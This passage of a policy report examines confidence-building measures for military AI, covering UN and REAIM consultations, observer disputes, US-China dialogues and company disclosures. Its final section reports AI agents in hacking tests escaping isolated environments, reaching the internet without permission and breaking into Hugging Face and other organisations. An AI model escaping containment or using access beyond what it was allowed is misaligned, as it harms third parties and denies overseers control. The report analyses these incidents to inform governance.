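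Pakistan and the United Kingdom agree that CBMs can coexist with a treaty, but they disagree about whether CBMs can achieve much without one. A government that wants a treaty has reason to fear that its opponents will accept a hotline and then declare the problem solved. The British argument is also sound, because a ban on certain weapons would not establish whom a commander should call after an accident. But that argument does not show that voluntary measures could replace a ban.

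The dispute makes UNIDIR's scores harder to interpret. A code of conduct for autonomous weapons scored only 3.0 for acceptability, but Puscas suggests that some states may like the idea and fear that promoting it would weaken their case for a treaty. Treaty supporters are likely to be similarly suspicious of companies that offer to help draft voluntary measures, even if nobody objects to the text.

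### RAISE, a forum run with Microsoft

UNIDIR held the first meeting of the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024, two months before it consulted states. According to UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024), the participants came mainly from industry and research, with some government representatives.

They chose six priorities, which Afina and Persi Paoli (2024) set out in a policy brief of the same title:

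- a shared base of knowledge
- trust
- the human role in AI systems
- data practices
- the management of systems from design to disposal
- the ways in which AI could destabilise relations between states

Trust is the priority most closely related to confidence-building measures (CBMs). Afina and Persi Paoli distinguish trust among states, trust in the technology and trust in people, including commanders and the companies that supply the systems. They list CBMs as one way to build trust among states. They also recommend table-top exercises that bring together armed forces, officials, companies and civil society.

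Another recommendation is to turn legal requirements into technical ones. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, but an engineer who builds a target-recognition system also needs to know which errors matter most and in what conditions to test for them. Lawyers and engineers would have to work this out together. An incident-sharing agreement would also have to translate diplomats' phrases, such as "serious malfunction", into something a lab's monitoring software could detect.

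UNIDIR would build shared knowledge by maintaining a lexicon of how different states use terms such as "autonomy" and "control". Afina and Persi Paoli consider universal definitions unattainable, so the lexicon would only record the differences. The OSCE's exchange of national cyber terms began in much the same way.

UNIDIR describes RAISE as neutral and independent, but Microsoft, which supported the RAISE brief along with South Korea, has a stake in any rules for suppliers because it sells software and cloud services to armed forces. Microsoft also helps to fund the UNIDIR programme that produced the brief, the 2024 survey and a later report on regional consultations. The programme's other funders in 2024 were the governments of Britain, South Korea and seven continental European states.

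The priorities do not obviously favour Microsoft. They include incentives for companies to comply with agreed norms, ways to verify compliance and guidelines for military procurement. But Afina and Persi Paoli do not report how many people took part or where they disagreed. Several of their recommendations also call for further studies, networks or platforms, some of which RAISE could run.

RAISE met again on 4–6 September 2024, days before an intergovernmental summit on military AI in Seoul (UNIDIR, *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)*, 2024). It has since added a yearly conference open to anyone (UNIDIR, *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025*, 2025). At the 2025 conference, a deputy head of UNIDIR said it was "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technology community from the outset in designing rules for AI safety and security (UN News, *AI's 'Oppenheimer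 moment'*, 2025). UNIDIR therefore had a public position on industry's role before it began a new round of consultations with governments that May.

### Five regional consultations in 2025

The Seoul summit was part of a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. To prepare for the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, the Spanish, South Korean and Dutch governments held five regional consultations in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York between May and December 2025. UNIDIR ran the discussions, which included sessions for companies, academics and civil society. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), a report funded by South Korea and Spain, summarises all five consultations.

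In consultations in 2024, governments acknowledged that companies mattered. In a similar round in 2025, they went further. Participants in every region thought companies played a decisive part through their choices about design, data, testing and maintenance, and many thought structured engagement with them was necessary. Participants also worried about losing sovereignty to suppliers and about companies that might sell the same system to an adversary.

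Most of the states consulted expected to buy military AI from abroad. They wanted suppliers to disclose how they had trained and tested a system, and contracts to specify who would be liable if it failed after the sale. These concerns also matter for CBMs, because a government that cannot find out why an imported drone crossed a border can explain little to its neighbour.

Participants saw governments leading on norms and policy, and companies explaining what AI systems can and cannot do. They saw civil society groups, academics and think tanks examining progress, finding gaps and providing independent analysis. Large technology companies often had some process for considering issues such as privacy and responsible use, but specialised defence firms might not. Governments that consult only the well-known AI labs when designing a confidence-building measure could therefore miss the companies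 that build the labs' models into weapons.

The regions emphasised different problems:

- **Europe and North America.** Participants linked the growth of a military AI industry to the war in Ukraine. They questioned the assumption that regulation holds back innovation.
- **West Asia and the Middle East.** Participants regarded states as the main actors, since government agencies do much of the region's research. They spoke of distrust between states and between sectors, and of the growing power of large technology companies. Some feared that AI could speed up a conventional conflict in South Asia until it turned nuclear, which they saw as a reason for CBMs.
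- **Africa.** Many participants were most concerned that armed groups would obtain AI. Some wanted to begin with the harm that AI might do to particular communities, because international norms could conflict with local values.
- **Latin America and the Caribbean.** Participants said that the region lacked an established community of experts, and that some governments consulted mainly defence colleges. A number of states objected to describing greater lethality as an "opportunity" of responsible AI.
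- **Asia-Pacific.** Participants wanted wider representation within the region and more secure funding for research institutions.

Participants everywhere supported CBMs. They discussed incident reporting, red teaming, audits, tests of datasets, outside observers and digital forensics (reconstructing what a system did from the traces it leaves). They wanted measures that crossed geopolitical blocs, and neutral places to develop them. Several of these ideas also appeared in the 2023 workshop paper, so interest in its proposals extended well beyond the American and British institutions that dominated its author list.

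Views on addressing nuclear weapons differed by region. Some participants thought it would be relatively easy to build on the November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. But several Latin American and Caribbean states objected to the mention of nuclear weapons in the 2024 summit's final document. Their region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and they feared that such language could make the weapons seem legitimate.

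Many states also preferred to hold formal talks at the United Nations, where the rules of procedure are clear and every member can take part. Some regarded REAIM as Western-led, while others valued it because governments could meet companies there informally. If the talks moved to the UN under rules like those of its cyber security group, in which one state could block an organisation from taking part, more states might be represented, but labs and campaigners might lose access.

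Afina's report records many opinions but rarely gives the number of participants who held them. Phrases such as "a number of participants" could refer to three people or thirty. Some states also asked how the hosts chose whom to invite. The last meeting ended in December 2025, before American officials announced plans in 2026 for a line to discuss AI incidents with China, and governments might answer differently now that they have a concrete proposal to consider.

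### When participants had to choose

The consultations also included an exercise in which officials, company staff, academics and others played a government that was in a worsening conflict and had two months to buy three military AI systems. For each system, they could vote for only three of ten listed safeguards. Afina gives each safeguard's share of the vote by region. A safeguard that everyone chose would have received a third of the votes.

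The table shows three of the ten safeguards for one of the systems, software that helps commanders decide whether to use force. Afina does not give the number of voters, but the percentages allow an estimate. For instance, all the Latin American and Caribbean shares are multiples of one twenty-seventh, which fits 27 votes from nine people.

| Region | Estimated voters | Regular independent review | Buyer takes over all maintenance | Supplier discloses new vulnerabilities |
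|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43 | 2.3% | 14.7% | 6.2% |
| Asia-Pacific | 32 | 1.1% | 4.2% | 20.0% |
| Europe and North America | 10 | 16.1% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 11.1% | 0% | 14.8% |
| West Asia and the Middle East | 23 | 4.4% | 14.7% | 13.2% |

Independent review did well in only two regions, and in Asia-Pacific it appears to have received a single vote. Participants across the consultations had spoken well of outside reviews and audits as CBMs, but their support seems to have weakened when these measures had to compete with other safeguards. Confidentiality was one reason, and participants in Islamabad also stressed the state's authority over its own systems and data.

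Some participants suggested vetting the reviewers or giving the work to another government body or a parliamentary one. These measures might satisfy a buyer but not a rival. Most of the participants who wanted to take over maintenance also admitted that their countries lacked the people and skills to maintain advanced systems.

The exercise is only indirect evidence about CBMs. Participants had no rival to reassure, and they were buying equipment in a hurry, which favoured safeguards with immediate operational use. The regional contrast also depends on very few people, since the 16.1% for independent review in Europe and North America is about five votes.

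### How businesses differ from other groups

Companies, universities and campaigners differed in their responses to a European consultation much larger than UNIDIR's, although UNIDIR's reports often treat them as one "multi-stakeholder community". From February to June 2020, the European Commission invited comments on its plans for what became the AI Act and received 1,216 submissions. Political scientists later analysed 505 of them, all from identified organisations with a base in the EU.

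About 40% of the 505 responses came from companies and business associations. The researchers used six questions about the importance of concerns such as danger to safety or discrimination, and six about the importance of mandatory requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The researchers averaged each organisation's answers within each set, then used regression to estimate a typical score for each kind of organisation.

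| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses voiced less concern than every other group, by about half to two-thirds of a point (p < 0.01), and wanted less demanding rules. But they still rated most concerns and requirements towards the upper end of the scale, so they disagreed with the other groups more about how strict the rules should be than about whether to have any.

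In the written comments, respondents disagreed more sharply over who should check compliance. Businesses tended to favour self-regulation, while PICUM, a network that defends the rights of undocumented migrants, wanted "a trusted external actor" to do it. A rival government would probably agree with PICUM. If companies were the only outsiders helping to draft a CBM, there might be nobody involved who would argue strongly for independent checks.

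Technology companies scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, although the evidence for this difference is weaker (p < 0.10). Both groups wanted rules of about the same strictness. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Estimated business concern fell from about 4.1 where the sector was weakest to about 3.8 where it was strongest. If the same pattern held worldwide, the gap would be especially wide in the United States and China. Submissions from outside the EU showed a similar gap, but they came from too unrepresentative a group to establish whether the pattern holds worldwide.

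These organisations chose to take part and hoped to influence the regulator. They answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released, about a law that does not cover military systems. A company that supported record-keeping for European regulators in 2020 might still refuse to show the records to a foreign government.

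## Who takes part and who is left out: participation records and unofficial dialogues

Surveys and consultations record only the views of those who took part. Attendance lists and accreditation rules give a better idea of who was missing, but little idea of who spoke or persuaded others. Company employees may also attend as advisers in a national delegation, so a count of companies would miss them.

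### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Some of the most detailed public records come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and incendiary weapons. Its 128 member states also discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight.

CCW's *Final report* (2025) lists 85 member states at that year's annual meeting. Forty were from Europe, 20 from Asia, the Pacific and the Middle East, 13 from the Americas and 12 from Africa. Seven academic and non-governmental organisations attended, including the University of Geneva and the campaign groups Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots. The International Committee of the Red Cross also attended, but the report lists no AI lab or arms manufacturer. The meeting dealt only with procedure, so companies had little reason to go.

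The treaty's expert group on autonomous weapons is a better test, because it discusses what the rules should say. UNODA lists five working papers for the group's two sessions in 2026. Egypt and Türkiye wrote one each, the chair wrote a summary, and the other two came from the Red Cross and the Human Flag Association, a non-governmental group. Stop Killer Robots organised three of the seven side events. No AI company organised an event or submitted a paper, although one side event covered the procurement of military AI and another was a conversation with investors.

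Engineers' work can still reach the talks through a government. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a Brazilian working paper that presents a standard from IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, as a building block for CBMs. Academics also attend the talks to study the negotiators. According to ACGO's *Geneva* (2026), a research team at the University of Halle took a questionnaire on national positions to the March session and talked to delegates from Germany, Austria and the United States.

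Counting only the countries that take part gives a delegation of twenty the same weight as a delegation of one. CCW's *List of participants* (2019) names the people governments registered for the expert group's sessions in March and August 2019. Delegations differed greatly in size that year, though they may have changed since.

| Country | People listed | From a defence science or technology agency |
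|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20 | 4 |
| France | 15 | 0 |
| Germany | 12 | 0 |
| Brazil | 11 | 0 |
| Canada | 9 | 1 |
| India | 8 | 1 |
| China | 5 | 1 |
| Djibouti | 1 | 0 |
| Kuwait | 1 | 0 |

Japan's delegation included a university professor, while all five Chinese delegates worked for the government. Djibouti's only delegate was its ambassador in Geneva, who would normally have to follow many other UN subjects. A small delegation can state its government's position on an incident-reporting rule, but it may struggle to judge whether a lab could follow the rule. Larger delegations did not necessarily have more relevant expertise. Iraq registered at least 11 people, but at least four worked for its mine-clearance directorate.

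### The dispute over observers

The CCW has long allowed observers, such as the Red Cross, campaign groups and the European Union, to speak at its meetings. Russia has repeatedly challenged this practice. At the 2023 annual meeting, it argued that observers should speak only in informal sessions (Varella and Acheson, 2023, *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*). The whole meeting became informal, and states negotiated its final document behind closed doors, according to a report by Reaching Critical Will (*CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes*). A year later, Russia again refused to confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers, and the meeting again went ahead informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

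Reaching Critical Will is a disarmament group that attends as an observer, so it has an interest in the dispute. But government documents confirm that the dispute was serious. In Australia's *Working paper* (2025), Australia and 49 supporting states protested that attempts to keep observers from participating fully had "once again dominated our proceedings". Most of the supporters were European or Latin American. No African state joined, nor did the United States, China or India, though a government may decline to sign a protest for many reasons.

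A Russian-language working paper in the records of CCW (2025) proposed a compromise for a related meeting, under which non-state bodies could attend formal sessions and submit papers. Each could speak once, in an informal segment after states had discussed every substantive agenda item. Under such a rule, an engineer who noticed that a proposed definition made no technical sense could not say so until the discussion was over.

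The quarrel also made it hard to find a chair for the meetings. In September 2025 three regional groups of states reported that they had no candidate for that year's session. A Ugandan ambassador eventually agreed on condition that the meeting be cut from three days to one and include no general debate. The meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025).

The treaty's five-yearly review conference opened on 16 November 2026. The day before, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to observers again. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) confirms that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening day.

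About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed that states start negotiating a treaty, but the CCW works by consensus, so any member could block the proposal. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Early on 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target of 2028, and left open whether it would be legally binding.

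Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The opponents were governments with a veto, which they would have kept however long campaigners spoke, so the limits on observers do not explain the weak result. But over the next two years states will discuss what the instrument should contain, and they may need technical advice on matters such as testing and malfunctions. A company or institute that wants to give such advice would be safest finding a government sponsor.

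### Summits and UN exchanges on military AI

The REAIM summits on military AI are easier for companies and charities to attend, because the host governments decide whom to invite. Easier access has not produced wider agreement between states. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At Seoul in 2024, about 60 of the more than 90 countries present endorsed a longer text, but China did not. At A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final document, and neither China nor the United States did. Inviting companies did not necessarily cause this decline, because the texts also became more specific over the three summits and the American government changed.

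In a separate process, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General in December 2024 to collect views on military AI from governments, civil society, scientists and industry, and it later agreed to hold informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Written submissions are an easy way to take part, but contributors cannot answer a diplomat who misunderstands their submission or object when the discussion changes direction.

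The heads of large companies can reach much more powerful audiences. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Amodei proposed that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally build a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting.

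Clément Delangue, who heads the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, gave the council a different view. OpenAI's models had broken into his company's systems that summer. When his staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, the safeguards blocked their requests, so they used an open Chinese model. Delangue argued that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic favour. Diplomats who heard only from those two labs might therefore not have realised that the proposals could burden smaller developers.

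### What keeps people out

Visa problems can keep both researchers and diplomats out of international meetings, even when they are invited. In 2019 Canada refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Vancouver. That October a Russian official did not receive an American visa for the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York, and Russia's protests delayed the committee's work.

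Travel is also expensive, and little money is available to help. The CCW has a sponsorship programme for delegates who could not otherwise afford to come. It paid for delegates from El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Venezuela to attend the expert group's session in July 2022 (CCW, 2022). Only Australia and the Philippines contributed to the programme during the period covered by its later accounts (CCW, 2025). Online meetings cost much less. Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) describes an online consultation in January 2026 in which the expert group's chair went through changes to the draft text with observers, including civil society groups. Afina records that REAIM's 2025 consultation for Latin America and the Caribbean took place in New York and online, whereas the 2024 round was held in Santiago.

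Language also excludes people, though less visibly. The CCW translates its official documents into all six UN languages, but not the working papers in which governments make their proposals. Of the 19 working papers for the 2025 meeting, 15 were available only in English, two only in Spanish, one in English and Russian, and one in English and Chinese. None was available in French or Arabic, although several member states in Africa and the Middle East use those languages in government. Machine translation can now produce a readable version within minutes, but negotiators often argue over a single word, as they did over "negotiate", and a rough translation may hide the distinction they are arguing about.

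Secrecy makes it hard for some of the best-informed people to take part. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid trips to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Engineers elsewhere who work on classified systems or have signed non-disclosure agreements may be free to travel but unable to discuss the failures that other participants most want to understand.

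Sanctions and export controls can exclude people even when the law does not require it. In May 2019, after the United States restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, after American officials clarified the rules. A cautious organiser without good lawyers might have kept the ban. In March 2025 the United States put similar export restrictions on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host a dialogue on AI safety between Chinese and Western scientists a year earlier. The restrictions allow conversation but cover some technical information as well as equipment, so an American lab would need legal advice before sharing anything unpublished.

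Some groups gain access and still have little effect. In CIVICUS's *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool*, Federica Marconi, a researcher at Italy's Institute of International Affairs, observes that taking part does not guarantee that civil society shapes decisions. She also considers countries of the global south underrepresented in the discussion. She suggests that civil society groups work through national consultations, advisory bodies and official delegations as well as speaking for themselves at international meetings. In work on confidence-building measures, however, an expert who sits in one country's delegation may lose the trust of its rival.

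### How independent Chinese labs and institutes are

A measure meant to reassure the United States and China needs technical partners from both countries. Foreigners often ask whether a Chinese lab or institute can speak independently.

Many of the leading Chinese developers are private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba has shareholders around the world. They compete with one another and keep commercial secrets, but the state has considerable power over them. Since 2023, companies offering AI services to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if those services can influence opinion. A 2017 law also requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A rival government will therefore assume that a Chinese lab could not refuse an official request to change or withhold a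 report.

The research institutes are even closer to the state. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has backing from the science ministry and the city government, and Tsinghua University, which takes part in several dialogues with Americans, is a public university. Their researchers publish technical criticism of AI systems and sign statements with foreign colleagues, but they are much less likely to criticise the Chinese military in public.

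Whether an institute's ties to its government matter depends on its role. A well-connected Chinese institute may be an excellent partner in an unofficial dialogue, because its staff know what officials will accept and can take a message to them. The same connections make it a poor choice to check a Chinese lab's incident report on behalf of the United States. Chinese officials have reason for similar doubts about American labs, several of which have contracts with the Pentagon. An examiner from a third country might be easier to accept for checks on either country's labs.

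Chinese labs have joined some international commitments. In May 2024 the Beijing company Zhipu AI was one of 16 developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In January 2025 the United States added Zhipu to its export blacklist and accused it of helping to modernise China's military. American labs can hardly ignore such an accusation, but other Chinese companies can also see from Zhipu's case that signing a safety pledge will not protect them from being blacklisted.

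### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique.

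The accusations matter for confidence-building measures because some forms of cooperation produce the material that distillation uses. In a joint red-teaming exercise, an American lab could fear that a Chinese partner would train on its model's answers. The lab could limit the number of requests, have a neutral institute run the test or show the partner only a summary. A test of a few thousand requests would probably contribute little to a competitor's training, but the lab's lawyers might still block it so soon after a public accusation.

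Incident notices are less affected, because a notice that a model left its permitted network or gave a false warning of an attack contains almost nothing that another developer could use for training. Labs that cannot share access to their models could therefore begin by exchanging notices or agreeing on what a notice should contain. But a company that thinks its counterpart steals from it may also doubt the counterpart's account of an accident.

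### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI so that a few American companies do not dominate it. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council in September that steps taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of US export controls on advanced chips, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open-source ones.

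A serious concern for countries with no leading lab is that even a seemingly neutral confidence-building measure could make them dependent on foreign companies. If only well-tested models may operate near a border, for example, a country that cannot afford the tests would have to buy from a foreign company that can. The new organisation could give such countries a place to raise this concern and perhaps help them train their own experts.

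The new organisation could also split the discussion. If Chinese labs reported incidents to one organisation and American labs to another, neither government would learn much about the accidents it fears most. The two groups could reduce the problem by using the same reporting format. The new organisation is only a few months old, and its membership of 29 (about 15% of UN members) is better evidence of China's diplomatic appeal than of what its members will do together.

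### How an unofficial dialogue works

Unofficial dialogues avoid some of these obstacles because they need no accreditation and no state can veto an attendee, although a government can still refuse someone a visa or permission to travel. Usually an institute in each country chooses that country's participants, looking for people who know the subject and whom officials will listen to, such as retired generals, former diplomats and senior scientists. Foundations often pay for the travel. The choice of participants shapes the result, since organisers tend to invite people they know and avoid those who might wreck the meeting.

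The organisers next set the confidentiality rules. Many dialogues use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. This lets an American participant admit, for example, that a Pentagon policy is unclear. Participants may receive a briefing paper beforehand so they start from the same facts.

After the discussion, some groups draft a joint text. Suppose the Americans want each side to report any AI malfunction near the other's forces, but the Chinese object that this would include disputed waters. The group might settle on "malfunctions that the other side could mistake for an attack" and leave out geography. Everyone can sign that sentence, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is whether the rule applies in disputed waters. Groups that cannot agree may publish a chair's summary instead, or keep the text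 private.

Participants then report to their own governments, often separately. Officials may ask what the other side meant by a phrase or suggest a question for the next meeting, so messages can pass in both directions. But each participant chooses what to emphasise, so the two governments could form quite different impressions of the same meeting. For example, the American group might report that the Chinese were open to a hotline, while the Chinese group reports that the Americans would not discuss patrols.

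### Three dialogues compared

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side, and the early American participants included John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together leading AI scientists and governance researchers. The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence, which Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels started in 2020, has a wider regional membership and includes both officials and outside experts.

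| Dialogue | Who takes part | Main public output |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | American and Chinese security experts, including former officials and officers | Essays by participants and work on a glossary of AI terms |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists and governance experts, mostly from China, North America and Europe | Signed statements on dangerous abilities, emergency planning and human control |
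| Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence | Officials and experts from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States | Reports with recommendations on AI policy |

The scientists have produced the most specific joint texts. In Beijing in March 2024, they called for "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. In Venice that September, they urged governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, including through incident reporting. Scientists are free to sign such statements partly because they do not have to carry them out.

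Brookings and Tsinghua have published less, but their participants are better placed to explain how a military or foreign ministry would react. Their glossary could do for AI what the OSCE's lists of national terms do for cyber security.

The wider forum involves more countries than the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, with seven governments or blocs on four continents, but none from Africa or Latin America. China, the rival that a confidence-building measure would have to reassure, is not a member either. The forum mostly discusses civilian policy. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is a briefing guide that participants received before the forum's meeting of 23 July 2026. They could discuss the US-China divide and agree on how to respond, but they could not find out directly whether China would accept their proposals.

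### Did these talks produce the 2024 nuclear statement?

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Supporters of unofficial dialogue often give it some of the credit. This is plausible, because the Brookings–Tsinghua group had by then been discussing military AI for five years, and people as senior as Fu Ying could take an idea to officials.

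The American half of the statement needs no such explanation. The US government had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, and American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva later that month. The idea therefore also reached Beijing through official channels.

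The public evidence does not show why China agreed, or why it did so in November 2024. Unofficial talks may have convinced Chinese experts that the proposal was not a trap. Chinese leaders may also have wanted a modest success at their last meeting with Biden, or decided that the promise would not constrain them, since it did not define human control or allow anyone to check compliance.

A match between what a dialogue discussed and what governments later did can also mislead, because a group that discusses thirty ideas over five years will probably have discussed whichever one governments adopt. A fair test would also count the ideas that governments did not adopt. For example, they have not adopted the Beijing red lines as a joint commitment, although some of the world's best-known AI scientists signed them. The dialogues probably made the nuclear statement somewhat easier to reach, but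 there is no good evidence that the two presidents would have failed to agree without them.

### Small groups and broad ones

Small groups have advantages. Twenty people who meet every year can admit mistakes to each other and redraft a sentence over dinner. At the CCW, about 100 countries could not get the negotiation they wanted. The consensus rule contributed more to this than the number of countries did, since a small group can also get stuck if its members have vetoes. But each additional country with a veto is another that could block agreement.

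The case for broad participation rests on legitimacy and compliance. Pakistan's warning about denial of technology suggests how a developing country might react to a reporting standard that Americans and Chinese designed in private. Broad membership also brings in knowledge that the big powers lack. A country that imports its drones may know better than their manufacturer how they behave in heat or dust, or after a rushed repair. However, there is little evidence that inclusion improves compliance, because most measures for AI are too new for anyone to have observed whether states follow them.

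The right size for a dialogue depends on the measure. A crisis line between Washington and Beijing concerns two governments, and their labs can advise on it without other countries taking part. An incident format that many countries will use needs broader advice from the start, because it would be hard to change later. Organisers can also widen a small dialogue with little effort by publishing a draft for comment or holding an online session like the one for CCW observers in January 2026, although people speak less candidly when they expect outsiders to read the result.

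The results of small and broad dialogues are hard to compare because the confidentiality that helps participants speak candidly also hides what the dialogues achieved. Officials rarely say that they took an idea from a think tank, while think tanks have a strong incentive to claim credit because they need to impress funders. Many experts attend several dialogues, so even a participant may not know which meeting changed an official's mind.

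Better evidence sometimes appears decades later. In the 1960s American and Soviet scientists discussed the dangers of missile defences at the Pugwash conferences, an unofficial forum on nuclear weapons. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still defended such systems to President Johnson, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting them. Historians later used interviews and Soviet records to trace how the scientists' arguments had reached Soviet officials, though they disagree about how much difference the arguments made. To trace the influence of the AI dialogues, researchers would need similar material from both governments, such as dated memos showing what officials thought before and after a meeting.

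## What AI companies disclose and share in practice

Unofficial dialogues leave few public records, but in 2025 and 2026 AI companies published a good deal about how their models fail and how they test them. This material can support a confidence-building measure if a foreign government can see it, check it and rely on the company to provide it again in a crisis. Foreign officials can read much of this material but can seldom check it, and most of it became public only because a company chose to publish it.

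### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face detected an AI agent in its systems and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's staff did not connect the intrusion to their tests until 20 July. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and made its role public on 21 July.

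Hugging Face knew for at least four days that an AI agent had attacked it but had heard nothing from OpenAI, the company responsible. If the victim had been a power company in a rival state, its government would have spent those days guessing whether another state was behind the attack. A hotline would not have helped, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report.

OpenAI released the details in stages. Its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) named one of the models involved and promised a fuller investigation. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for disclosure, including one from Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI added seven bullet points on 28 July, while the Hugging Face report ran to 23 pages (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published a full technical report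 on 26 August. On the same day, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research published their own investigation.

OpenAI also disclosed in its August account that an internal team had seen signs of trouble in late May, when an agent used an unauthorised message board and reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. Outsiders could check OpenAI's account of the break-in against the victim's records, although OpenAI had contributed to the Hugging Face report. They had no comparable way to check what OpenAI's staff had known in May.

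OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which began two days after OpenAI's statement. The review found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave them access. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. This is some of the best evidence for incident sharing, because one company's disclosure led a competitor to find break-ins that two victims had missed.

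| Case | Break-in | Lab recognised it | Lab notified the victims | Lab told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 21 July |
| Three Anthropic cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one could not be reached | 30 July |
| A fourth Anthropic case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

Both companies published within about a week of recognising their first cases, which is quick for corporate disclosure. The longer delay came before that, when nobody at the lab knew what its model had done. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, and staff found it only while collecting transcripts for METR, so preparing for an outside examiner improved the company's own record. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

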